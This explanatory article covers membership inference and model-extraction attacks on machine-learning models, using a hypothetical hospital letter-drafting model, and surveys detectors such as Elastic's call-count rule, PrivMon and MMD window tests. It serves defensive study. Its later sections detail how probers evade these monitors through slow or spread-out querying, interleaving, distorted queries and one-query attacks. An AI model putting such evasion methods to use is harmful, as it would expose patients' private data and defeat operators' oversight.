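# Responding to membership probing of AI models: detection, investigation, retraining and policy changes

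## What membership probing is and when it exposes data

Membership inference means using a machine-learning model's behaviour to work out whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a table row or a letter, was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The person making the inference usually cannot see the training data and has access only to the model, often through the same interface as any customer. Probing means querying a model repeatedly to reveal training data or membership, regardless of who does it or why. If probing has succeeded, or probably has, the resulting disclosure of training data, or of someone's membership in it, is called a data exposure.

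The idea began with medical datasets, where statisticians asked whether published summaries revealed who had taken part. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained models on retail records using Google's and Amazon's commercial platforms, then queried the models as a customer would. They could tell whether a record had been in the training data with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's platform and 74% on Amazon's. Retail records are not especially sensitive, but the same method applies to a model trained on patients who all have one disease, where showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

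A hypothetical company sells hospitals a language model for drafting clinical letters. It fine-tuned a general model, which means it trained the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset contains 40,000 letters from cancer clinics, all about patients the clinics treated for cancer. Hospital staff log in and query the model over the internet. It returns text and, on request, the probability it gave to each word. Anyone who can show that a patient's letter was in the dataset can therefore show that the patient has had cancer.

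### Why a model behaves differently on its training data

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Training on each of the 40,000 letters adjusted the company's model to predict that letter's phrasing slightly better. A letter that the same clinic wrote a month later had no such effect. Other things being equal, the model will therefore have a slightly lower loss on the first letter than on the second, and a prober has only that difference to work with. Differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model, reduces the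 difference.

The difference is largest when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues formalized this as a theorem in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). They measured a prober's advantage as the true positive rate (the share of members the test flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). For a model that sorts inputs into classes, even a very crude test has an advantage equal to the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If the model is right on 95% of its training data and 85% of new data, the advantage is ten percentage points.

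A model can expose membership even if it performs as well on new data as on its training data. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that generalised almost normally and still let an accomplice with a secret key recover membership nearly perfectly. That case needs a malicious trainer, but an ordinary model can also be at risk because the gap is an average. A model can learn most of its data in a general way while memorising a few outlying records. Small datasets make this worse. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models built on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily. So the company cannot clear its model merely by checking that it drafts new letters as well as old ones.

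### The membership game and the simplest test

Researchers describe the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and a prober. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the same population, one the model never trained on.
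3. The challenger hands the record to the prober and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The prober queries the model, studies the outputs, and may also collect other records from the population and train models of their own.
5. The prober guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins if the guess matches the coin.

Records used in training and records left out come from the same population, so a record alone gives no indication of which group it belongs to. Any accuracy above 50% must come from information obtained from the model.

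The simplest method is to guess "member" if the model's loss on the record falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a prober tests four letters against the hospital model with a threshold of 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic short, looks at only four consecutive words in each. The loss on a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it, and the prober averages the four losses for each letter.

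| Letter | Probabilities of the four words | Average loss | Guess | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up after surgery | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.27 | Member | Member |
| New referral | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 1.11 | Non-member | Non-member |
| Standard appointment reminder | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.11 | Member | Non-member |
| Report on a very rare tumour | 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.83 | Non-member | Member |

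The two mistakes are typical. The reminder has a low loss because every clinic words its reminders alike, so the model would predict it easily whether or not it had trained on that copy. The rare-tumour report is hard to predict, and training on it lowered its loss only to 0.83.

A better test accounts for how surprising each letter should be to the model. Carlini and colleagues train many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half with the record in their training data and half without. They fit a bell curve to the scores from each half and check which curve better fits the real model's score. If shadow models score the tumour report around 2.0 without training on it and around 0.8 with it, the real model's score of 0.83 is strong evidence of membership. If they score the reminder at about 0.11 either way, its low loss is not evidence of membership. This likelihood-ratio test remains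 the state of the art when the prober can train enough shadow models, according to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026). Under label-only access, where the service returns its answer without any probability or confidence score, a prober cannot see the loss and must rely on indirect signs.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is a poor way to grade a membership test because it can hide a failure to identify members. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss threshold against an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. On the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than chance. On the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. The test was therefore good at showing that an image had *not*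 been in the training data, which is rarely what a prober wants to know.

They also compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Applied to the members in the hospital case, the first attack would expose 40 letters with certainty, and the second would expose none with any confidence.

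The usual measure is therefore the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, commonly 0.1% or less. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold had a true positive rate of 0% against the image classifier, and the likelihood-ratio test had a rate of 8.4% against a similar model. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the measure also suits European data-protection law, under which the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

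False positives matter this much because most people a prober might ask about are non-members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. If p is the share of members among the records tested, then

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

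Suppose a prober tests letters about 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members. With a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, so half its flags are wrong. If the false positive rate rises to 1%, it flags the same 10 members and 99 non-members. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model of Texas hospital stays caught 86% of members, but Jebreel and colleagues calculate that it also flagged 39% of non-members. If one candidate in ten were a member, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

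The company needs the same two rates for its own alarms, where the positives are attacks and the negatives are ordinary traffic. It usually judges traffic by the window, which is a batch of consecutive queries from one account or many.

### Data extraction, model extraction and document stores

Security catalogues tend to group several attacks under one heading, even though the attacks have different victims and require different fixes. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers membership inference as well as the copying of whole models. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* lists a 2024 paper under data extraction, although the researchers extracted part of a production language model rather than its training data.

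Data extraction means getting a model to output text or images from its training data, such as a paragraph of somebody's clinic letter. Membership inference gives only a yes or no answer about whether something was in the training data. The two are easy to confuse because extraction often includes a membership test. In the basic method described in MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, the prober samples a lot of text from the model, then runs a membership test to pick out the passages that probably came from the training data. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that language models can produce near-verbatim text that was never in their training data, so an investigator has to compare the output with the training data itself. They also describe how data can leak without a prober, when a clinician accepts an autocomplete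 suggestion that puts another patient's name and phone number in the note.

Model extraction targets the model rather than its training data. An attacker collects enough of the model's answers to train a copy with similar abilities. The loss is commercial because, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the attacker gains unlimited use of the service without paying the owner. A rival who copied the hospital model's drafting skill this way would hurt the company without necessarily learning anything about any patient.

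In a retrieval system, a language model looks up documents in a store and answers from them. Suppose a hospital connects the company's model to its current files and a user gets it to quote a letter that the user has no right to see. The user has read a stored document, which the model may never have been trained on. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists taking data from such stores as a separate technique. The hospital can lock or delete the letter the same afternoon. If the model was trained on the letter, however, deleting the file doesn't remove the letter's influence, which is spread through the model's internal numbers. Removing that influence means training again without the letter or attempting unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data without starting over.

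### When membership alone does harm

For many models, revealing membership does little harm. Learning that a chatbot was trained on a public web page, for example, reveals nothing about the author's health. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that even in medicine, detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially when the hospital has removed identifying details, although it can reveal where someone received care.

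Membership probing causes harm when all the members of a dataset share a secret, such as having had addiction treatment. Jebreel and colleagues call this a confidential context. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe an employer who uses a cancer centre's prediction service to infer that a job applicant is a patient there, then hires someone with lower expected healthcare costs.

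In the game, the prober has the whole record, but somebody who has a patient's entire clinic letter can simply read the diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore tie the severity of the harm to what the model adds to the prober's existing knowledge, and to who could plausibly have that knowledge. In the hospital case, the worrying prober is someone who knows part of the record, such as a colleague who knows a patient's age, job, symptoms and weeks off work, and who drafts a plausible referral letter to test. Published success rates for membership tests mostly concern original records, and a test may perform differently on a reconstruction like this.

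Jebreel and colleagues make a stronger sceptical case. They argue that if a dataset covers only part of a population, a person can deny being in it, because a match might belong to someone else with the same characteristics. If it covers everyone, membership is no secret. They also reviewed well-known attacks on classifiers and found none that combined reliability, practical running requirements, and effectiveness against a competitive model that did not overfit. This is a serious objection to treating every membership score as a breach, but it is weaker for the hospital model. A clinic letter is long and particular, so a stranger is much less likely to match it than to match a handful of columns in a table. Jebreel and colleagues also require 95% precision before they count an inference as reliable, yet they say elsewhere that what matters is a significant shift in the attacker's belief.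 In the example of the 10,000 people, a flag raised the chance of cancer treatment from 1% to about 50%, which may be enough for an employer who wants to avoid healthcare costs to act on.

### Who probes, and whether anyone has attacked

A criminal might want to learn someone's diagnosis for blackmail, or use membership scores to separate real records from invented ones in extracted text. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* (2025) points out that knowing what went into a model can show competitors how its owner trained it. Most published probing comes from researchers. Auditors, inside the company or hired by it, run the same tests to measure leakage. They sometimes first plant canaries, which are unique made-up records, in training data or a document store to help detect or measure leaks. The auditor may be an AI agent, an arrangement that *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous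 Clinical Security Auditors* examines.

Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, probe models for evidence that a developer trained on their work, but this is hard to prove. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) judge that current tests on large language models cannot reliably show either that memorisation is present or that it is absent.

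All these people may send much the same queries, but they differ in purpose and permission. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) accordingly limit their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident to acts "without lawful authority". They give membership inference as an example, but as a scenario to plan for rather than a reported case.

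A brief search found no publicly confirmed malicious membership attack on a production model. MITRE grades each technique in its catalogue as feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (shown in an exercise on a realistic system) or realized (used by an attacker in a real incident). PromptRiskDB's *Infer Training Data Membership*, a third-party copy of MITRE's entry on this technique, grades it as feasible and lists no case studies. The broader entry that contains it is graded realized in another copy, insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, but that entry also covers model extraction, so its grade is not evidence of a membership attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found real attacks of two other kinds: evasion, where someone crafts inputs to fool a model, and poisoning, where someone corrupts its training data.

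One apparent counterexample describes a research study in which nobody attacked a hospital. OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes membership inference against medical models as an incident with realised harm. The study behind the entry, led by the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London, found that patients with rare diseases and from minority groups were especially exposed.

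The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no attack has occurred. A membership attack can consist entirely of well-formed queries from a paying account, which disrupt nothing, and a successful prober has no reason to disclose it. An operator that keeps no useful record of its queries would lack the evidence to confirm an attack.

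## Detecting probing by query volume and repetition

Some membership tests need thousands of queries and often send slight variations of the same input, so an operator can look for probing by checking query volume and repetition. A record of who called the model and when is enough to measure volume, but the operator needs access to the queries themselves to measure repetition.

### A rule that counts calls

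*AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) is a detection rule for organisations that run models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts AI models. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, published the rule in June 2026 and labels it ready for production. It raises an alert when one identity (a user or a piece of software with its own credentials) makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within 60 minutes.

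The rule reads CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a customer's cloud account. Every ten minutes it runs the same query over the past hour of log entries:

1. Keep the entries that record a successful call to a Bedrock model. Four operations count: InvokeModel, Converse and the streaming version of each.
2. Extract the model's identifier from the request parameters.
3. Group the calls by identity, cloud account and model, and count each group.
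4. Raise an alert for every group with at least 500 calls.

Each alert lists the network addresses, locations, client software and access keys behind the calls. The query runs six times an hour and one burst could trigger it repeatedly, so the rule combines alerts from the same identity and account for 60 minutes. The rule doesn't group alerts by model, so a burst against a second model in the same hour doesn't produce a separate alert.

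CloudTrail does not record the text of prompts, so the rule can only count calls. Elastic argues that content filters would be little help anyway, because the prompts and responses in a membership attack look harmless. An advantage of CloudTrail is that it logs these calls by default, whereas prompts appear only in a separate invocation log that the customer has to switch on. An intruder can switch that log off or redirect it, and Elastic has a companion rule, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), to detect this.

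The counting rule's investigation guide tells analysts to compare the volume with the same identity's past use of the model. If invocation logging is on, they should search the log for short prompts, repeated inputs and responses that vary little. The guide also recommends checking the network address, client software and recent permission changes for signs of stolen credentials, and looking for related alerts about bulk output. It treats the alert only as supporting evidence, and whether the alert reflects an attack has to be decided separately.

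Elastic files the rule under AML.T0024, the broad entry "Exfiltration via AI Inference API" in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and also cites the specific entry for membership inference, AML.T0024.000. The broad entry also covers model extraction and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's confidence scores. Of the three, MITRE grades only model extraction as realized. A count of calls can't be used to distinguish between them, because five hundred calls from someone copying the model look the same in CloudTrail as five hundred from someone testing patients' letters for membership.

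### What a fixed threshold misses

Elastic states that slow probing, or probing spread over several sets of credentials, will evade the rule. Suppose the hospital company runs its model on Bedrock and gives each hospital its own identity. A prober at one hospital could send eight queries a minute, or 480 an hour, without triggering an alert. The loss-threshold test needs only one query per letter if the service returns the probabilities, so the prober could test letters about 10,000 people in under 21 hours, or in about two hours with ten identities.

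The threshold also flags a lot of ordinary use. Elastic lists automated agents, chat applications, retrieval systems, evaluation runs and load tests as common causes of false alarms, and advises customers to adjust the threshold to their own traffic. False alarms increase if the company's application forwards every clinician's request to Bedrock under a single identity. With 200 clinicians each drafting three letters an hour, the application would make 600 calls an hour and trigger the rule all day. CloudTrail would not show which clinician sent each request, so the company would have to count queries by login in its own application.

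Elastic gives no measured true or false positive rate for the rule. It says definitive detection would require modeling each identity's normal call rate and the responses it usually receives. The rule is more plausible as a way to catch careless bulk querying, whatever the motive. The September 2026 version also has a tag for "LLMjacking", the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense.

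### Comparing each query with recent ones

The idea of looking for repetition came from work on evasion. Many evasion attacks on image classifiers send thousands of nearly identical images while searching for a small change that causes a mistake. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector that reduces each image to short codes computed from its pixels. Near-copies share most of their codes, so the detector flags any query that shares too many with an earlier one. It compares queries across all users because the researchers assumed that an attacker would have many accounts. It caught most of the attacks they tried within two to six queries.

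*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to attacks on training data. Its authors describe it as the first system to detect such attacks from the live stream of queries to a model. It covers image classifiers under label-only access, where a membership test has to rely on how well an image's label holds up when the image is altered. Labels for training images tend to survive more distortion than labels for new ones. Boundary attacks measure how much distortion it takes to change the label, which requires 4,000 to 5,000 queries per image. Augmentation attacks, which *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) introduced, shift or rotate the image slightly and record which versions keep their label. In the PrivMon tests, these needed only 5 or 11 queries per image.

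Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixels but hardly changes what it shows, so PrivMon compares images by content. It handles each new query as follows.

1. AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on public photographs, converts the image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that represents its visual content. Similar-looking images get vectors that lie close together.
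2. Locality-sensitive hashing turns the vector into a code of 2,048 bits. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is likely to give similar vectors similar codes.
3. The system uses the codes to pick out likely matches among the last 5,000 queries, then finds the two nearest by comparing distances.
4. It averages the distances to those two neighbours. If the mean is 350 or less, it treats the query as part of an attack and either refuses it or returns a random label.
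5. It adds the new query to the window and drops the oldest.

Each bit of the code records which side of a random dividing plane the vector falls on. For example, three lines could divide the space of two-number vectors, at right angles to the directions (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1). To get each bit, we multiply the vector by the corresponding direction, number by number, and add the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

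| Image | Feature vector | Sums | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | (3, 1) | 2, −1, 4 | 101 |
| Same photograph, slightly rotated | (2.8, 1.1) | 1.7, −0.6, 3.9 | 101 |
| Unrelated photograph | (−1, 2) | −3, 5, 1 | 011 |

The rotated copy gets the same code as the original, so the system measures the distance between them and can skip the unrelated photograph. This shortcut makes the search fast enough for live traffic. On the researchers' server, PrivMon used less than 3 GB of memory and could process more than 2.2 million images a day at 32 by 32 pixels, or about 540,000 at 64 by 64.

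The distance test doesn't depend on who sent the query. If a new image lies 120 and 260 from its two nearest neighbours, the mean is 190 and PrivMon refuses the query. If the distances are 340 and 520, the mean is 430 and PrivMon accepts it. Because the window contains everyone's queries, spreading an attack over ten accounts doesn't hide it, as it would from Elastic's rule. However, PrivMon can refuse honest users who happen to send similar images at about the same time. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare.

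### The counting argument

A window of 5,000 queries is short. On a service that receives a million queries a day, it covers about seven minutes, so a patient prober might wait for each query to leave the window before sending the next. Ko and colleagues argue that this would take too long. If a service handles Q queries a day, an attack needs M queries within T days, and the window holds w queries, then some window must contain at least

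⌈w / ⌈Q × T / M⌉⌉

attack queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. In their example, Q is 1 million, T is 30 days, M is 50,000 and w is 5,000. The service handles 30 million queries during the month. Even if the prober spaces the attack perfectly evenly, one query in every 600 belongs to it. Dividing 5,000 by 600 gives 8.3, so some window contains at least nine attack queries. Bunching them together would only put more in one window.

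To send only one attack query per window, the prober would have to wait for 5,000 queries to pass each time. Sending 50,000 attack queries this way would take 250 million queries of total traffic, or 250 days.

The result depends heavily on M. An augmentation attack on one image needs at most 11 queries. Sending one per window spreads them over 55,000 queries of total traffic, which the same service receives in about 80 minutes. A prober interested in a single person could easily wait that long. Quieter services have an advantage, because the same spacing would take nearly three days at 20,000 queries a day.

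### Results by type of attack

Ko and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary ones and measured how often each attack still gave the right answer once the detector started refusing queries. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small images in 100 classes. A success rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Membership attack | Queries per image | Success with no detector | Success with Blacklight | Success with PrivMon | Ordinary queries PrivMon flagged |
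|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary (HopSkipJump) | 3,954 | 0.955 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Boundary (QEBA) | 4,715 | 0.966 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.0% |
| Augmentation by rotation | 11 | 0.938 | 0.885 | 0.573 | 3.8% |
| Augmentation by shifting | 5 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.739 | 4.5% |

Both detectors defeat the boundary attacks, whose queries are nearly identical, and PrivMon catches them at the second query. Blacklight barely hinders augmentation attacks, which is the best evidence for comparing images by content instead of pixels. PrivMon is also weakest against these attacks. With PrivMon in place, the shifting attack still succeeds 74% of the time on CIFAR-100, although on CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten classes, PrivMon cut the attack's success rate from 79.3% to 53.5%.

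PrivMon also did better than Blacklight on a variation of the attack that uses video. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a prober can send them instead of shifted or rotated copies. This attack had a success rate of about 0.9 in most of the tests. On a detection scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, PrivMon scored 0.83 and 0.93 on two video collections, while Blacklight scored 0.75 and 0.70, but each test used only 200 ordinary and 200 attack samples.

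They also tested a model inversion attack that reconstructs a person's face from a face-recognition model, using about 57,000 queries per person. PrivMon cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 10% on one collection of faces and from 89% to 12% on another. Blacklight cut it to 6% and 12%. The attack's early queries closely resemble one another, so either detector can stop it near the start. Its later queries are more varied, and PrivMon's detection score over the whole sequence was only 0.70 on the first collection. The researchers warn that a prober who got past the early stage would be much harder to catch.

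On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, a false positive rate of 4.5% would wrongly flag 45,000 of them. The rate could be higher in practice, because the ordinary queries in these tests were mostly varied images from research collections, whereas real customers resubmit the same file or send a series of similar ones. The success rates are averages over all the images tested, and Ko and colleagues did not report the attacks' true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

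### Probers who know how the detector works

The counting argument holds only if attack queries in the same window resemble one another. A prober who tests many images at once can keep similar queries apart by sending one version of each image, then a second version of each, and so on. Ko and colleagues tried this with augmentation attacks on 2,500 images, mixed evenly with ordinary traffic. By the time the second version of an image arrived, the first had left the window. PrivMon missed 90% to 98% of the attack queries, and the attacks succeeded almost as often as with no detector.

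Enlarging the window to 100,000 queries restored much of the protection. PrivMon then missed 9% to 30% of attack queries, and attack success fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The larger window required little extra computation, but it made ordinary queries more likely to resemble another query. Across the four tests, the false positive rate rose from 2–9% to 5–10%.

Ko and colleagues calculate that evading the larger window would take about 1,196 days, because the prober could send only 23 of the 27,500 attack queries each day. This estimate looks far too high, because it allows only one attack query of any kind per window, when the prober only has to separate queries about the *same* image. The prober could cover all 2,500 images in eleven rounds, each spread over 100,000 queries of traffic, which would take about half a day at the measured speeds. The 250 days in the counting argument is too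 high for the same reason. If the 50,000 queries concern a dozen images, at about 4,200 each, the prober can interleave them and finish in three weeks.

The researchers also tried two ways of disguising the queries in a boundary attack. Leaving out any query that PrivMon would flag as too similar reduced the attack to guessing, because the attack depends on small steps. When they instead distorted each query so that AlexNet gave it a distant feature vector, PrivMon missed every attack query. At one strength of distortion, the attack still succeeded 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100, down from 86% and 97%. This method requires a copy of the detector's feature extractor, which is easy to get when the detector uses a public model such as AlexNet.

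### Tests that need only one query

A prober who needs only one query per record leaves no repetition to detect. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) presents a label-only attack of this kind, developed partly because detectors such as Blacklight make repeated querying risky. The prober first trains substitute models on similar data, then uses them to distort an image just enough that a model not trained on it should misclassify it. The prober sends the distorted image to the real model once and, if the label is still correct, concludes that the original was in the training data.

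OSLO runs almost entirely on the prober's own computers, where the model's operator has no logs. On CIFAR-100, it identified 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier label-only attack identified 0.3%. Sending more queries per image did not significantly improve the results. The method requires data closely resembling the training set, and Peng and colleagues demonstrated it only on image classifiers. A prober would still need 10,000 queries to test 10,000 records, so a volume count might detect a hurried search, but neither a volume count nor a repetition check would detect one query about one person.

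For the hospital model, the single-query problem predates OSLO, because the company returns word probabilities on request. A prober who has those can measure the loss on a letter directly, without sending any variations. PrivMon targets label-only attacks because its designers expect operators to withhold confidence scores. It also handles only images, so the company would need a detector designed for text traffic.

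A brief search found no independent retest of PrivMon. One alternative, in a patent titled *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models*, compares the model's internal activity during a batch of queries with its activity on known data. It compares them over the whole batch and within each class of output, and acts only if both differences are large. The second check is meant to avoid flagging honest users whose inputs are repetitive, such as surveillance video. If the training data is available, the method can also flag records that are unusually close to the queries, which would help the hospital company identify whose letters a prober may have been testing. The patent claims much lower false positive rates than conventional methods and outlines a version for language models, but an operator would need to test the method on its own traffic before relying on it.

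## Detecting probing of language models and document stores

A prober who tests a patient's letter with a single query leaves no near-copies for a detector like PrivMon to find, and the query looks like one from a clinician revising a letter. Queries used to copy a language model are also hard to recognise one at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested two published methods for spotting unusual text on individual queries from such attacks. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the methods scored 49.5 and 70.1.

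The detector they published in June 2026 examines windows of traffic instead. Hundreds of queries that each look ordinary can together form an unusual mix. If a hospital normally sends a mix of reminders, discharge summaries and referrals, someone probing a list of possible cancer patients would add many oncology referrals.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector needs a stock of past queries that the operator believes to be harmless, but no examples of attacks. It works as follows.

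1. A sentence encoder does for text what AlexNet does for images in PrivMon, turning every past query into a vector that reflects its meaning.
2. The operator draws two random batches of 1,500 past queries, measures how much they differ, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the score that 95% of these comparisons stay below.
3. Once 1,500 new queries have arrived, the detector compares them with 20 random batches of past queries and averages the 20 scores.
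4. If the average exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm for the whole window.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for comparing two samples. In words, its square is

average similarity within the past batch + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

In symbols, for past queries x₁ to xₘ and new queries y₁ to yₙ,

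MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over all pairs of different queries and the third pairs every past query with every new one. The function k gives the similarity of two vectors. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

Suppose pairs of past queries to the hospital model have an average similarity of 0.30. In an ordinary new window, the queries are about as similar to one another and to past queries, so the score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. In a window containing only a prober's referral letters, the average similarity might be 0.60 among the letters and 0.25 between the letters and past queries, which gives a score of 0.30 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40.

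Mixing in ordinary queries weakens the signal quickly because the expected score shrinks with the square of the prober's share of the window. If the prober's letters make up 10% of the window, the expected score falls from 0.40 to 0.004. At 5% it is 0.001, which is easy to mistake for random variation between two ordinary batches. Larger windows help by reducing that variation.

### Results on model extraction

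Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and ordinary query sets, using four methods of model extraction. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts built from a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included medical questions people had asked a chatbot, news stories, and film reviews. For each pair, they varied the share of attack traffic in windows of 1,500 queries. They also adapted several older detectors to work on the same windows.

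| Detector | Ordinary windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of past traffic, allowing for its normal spread. It does better than MMD when attacks make up 5% of traffic, but raises many more false alarms. A service that receives a million queries a day fills about 667 windows in that time. At these rates, MMD would raise two false alarms a day and Mahalanobis distance would raise about 95.

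MMD's false positive rate is lower than expected, since a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of ordinary windows. This is probably because step 3 averages comparisons with 20 past batches, so a new window's score varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When the researchers compared each window with only one past batch, the false positive rate rose to 5.3%.

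SEAT and PRADA were originally detectors for image queries. SEAT looks for pairs of similar queries, and PRADA examines the distances between each query and its nearest neighbours. Without adaptation, neither distinguished attackers from ordinary users on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers. PRADA had caught every attack in its original tests on images, so a detector's success against one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will work against another.

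The operator also has to choose the size of the window and whose queries go into it. On five of the pairs, when 5% of the traffic was an attack, MMD caught 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500. When all the queries came from an attacker, MMD caught nearly all windows even at 100 queries. The hospital company could therefore run two checks, one on large windows that pool every account and another on small windows for each account. The per-account windows should be small because a clinician who drafts three letters an hour takes 500 working hours to fill a window of 1,500 queries but 33 hours to fill one of 100.

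A prober interested in one patient would evade both checks, but one testing 10,000 letters would find that harder. If those letters made up 5% of pooled traffic, they would be spread over about 133 windows, and a single alarm might be enough to start an investigation. However, the 59% detection rate is an average over attacks that differ widely. Queries derived from Wikipedia were harder to catch than templated ones, and a prober whose letters closely match ordinary traffic might go undetected in every window.

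### Disguised queries and contaminated reference data

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who choose their queries to resemble ordinary traffic, using one attack that copies a model for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. At 5% attack traffic, one form of disguise reduced detection from 84% to 70%, and another reduced it to 78%. At 10% or more, MMD still detected the attack in every window. The disguised queries were also less useful for training a copy, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

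A membership prober may not face the same trade-off. Someone copying a model needs queries that cover its abilities, so restricting the choice of queries reduces what the copy learns. But a prober testing a patient's letter needs only that letter, which resembles ordinary traffic. They can also add any number of unrelated drafting requests without affecting the loss on the letter. The film-review results therefore probably overstate how much a membership prober would lose by evading detection.

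The detector also depends on the past traffic containing no attack queries. To see what happens when it does, the researchers added some to the reference data and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Ordinary windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack traffic | Flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
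| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 10% contamination, the detector accepted as normal every window with nine ordinary queries for each attack query, and flagged nearly all the clean windows. MMD still caught all windows of pure attack traffic at every level of contamination.

If a prober was already active when the hospital company collected its reference data, the data may include the prober's queries. The company could start from queries it has good reason to trust, such as letters that known staff drafted during a supervised trial. It would also have to update the data as its customers change, because a new children's hospital would send different letters and could trigger false alarms. A slow prober's queries could enter the reference data with each update, so the company should check new traffic before adding it.

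### Whether the results carry over to membership probing

All these tests concern model extraction, and even there the results depend heavily on how the attacker chooses queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that follows an extraction attack from the first query to the finished copy. It retests MMD, SEAT and PRADA on queries from two attacks.

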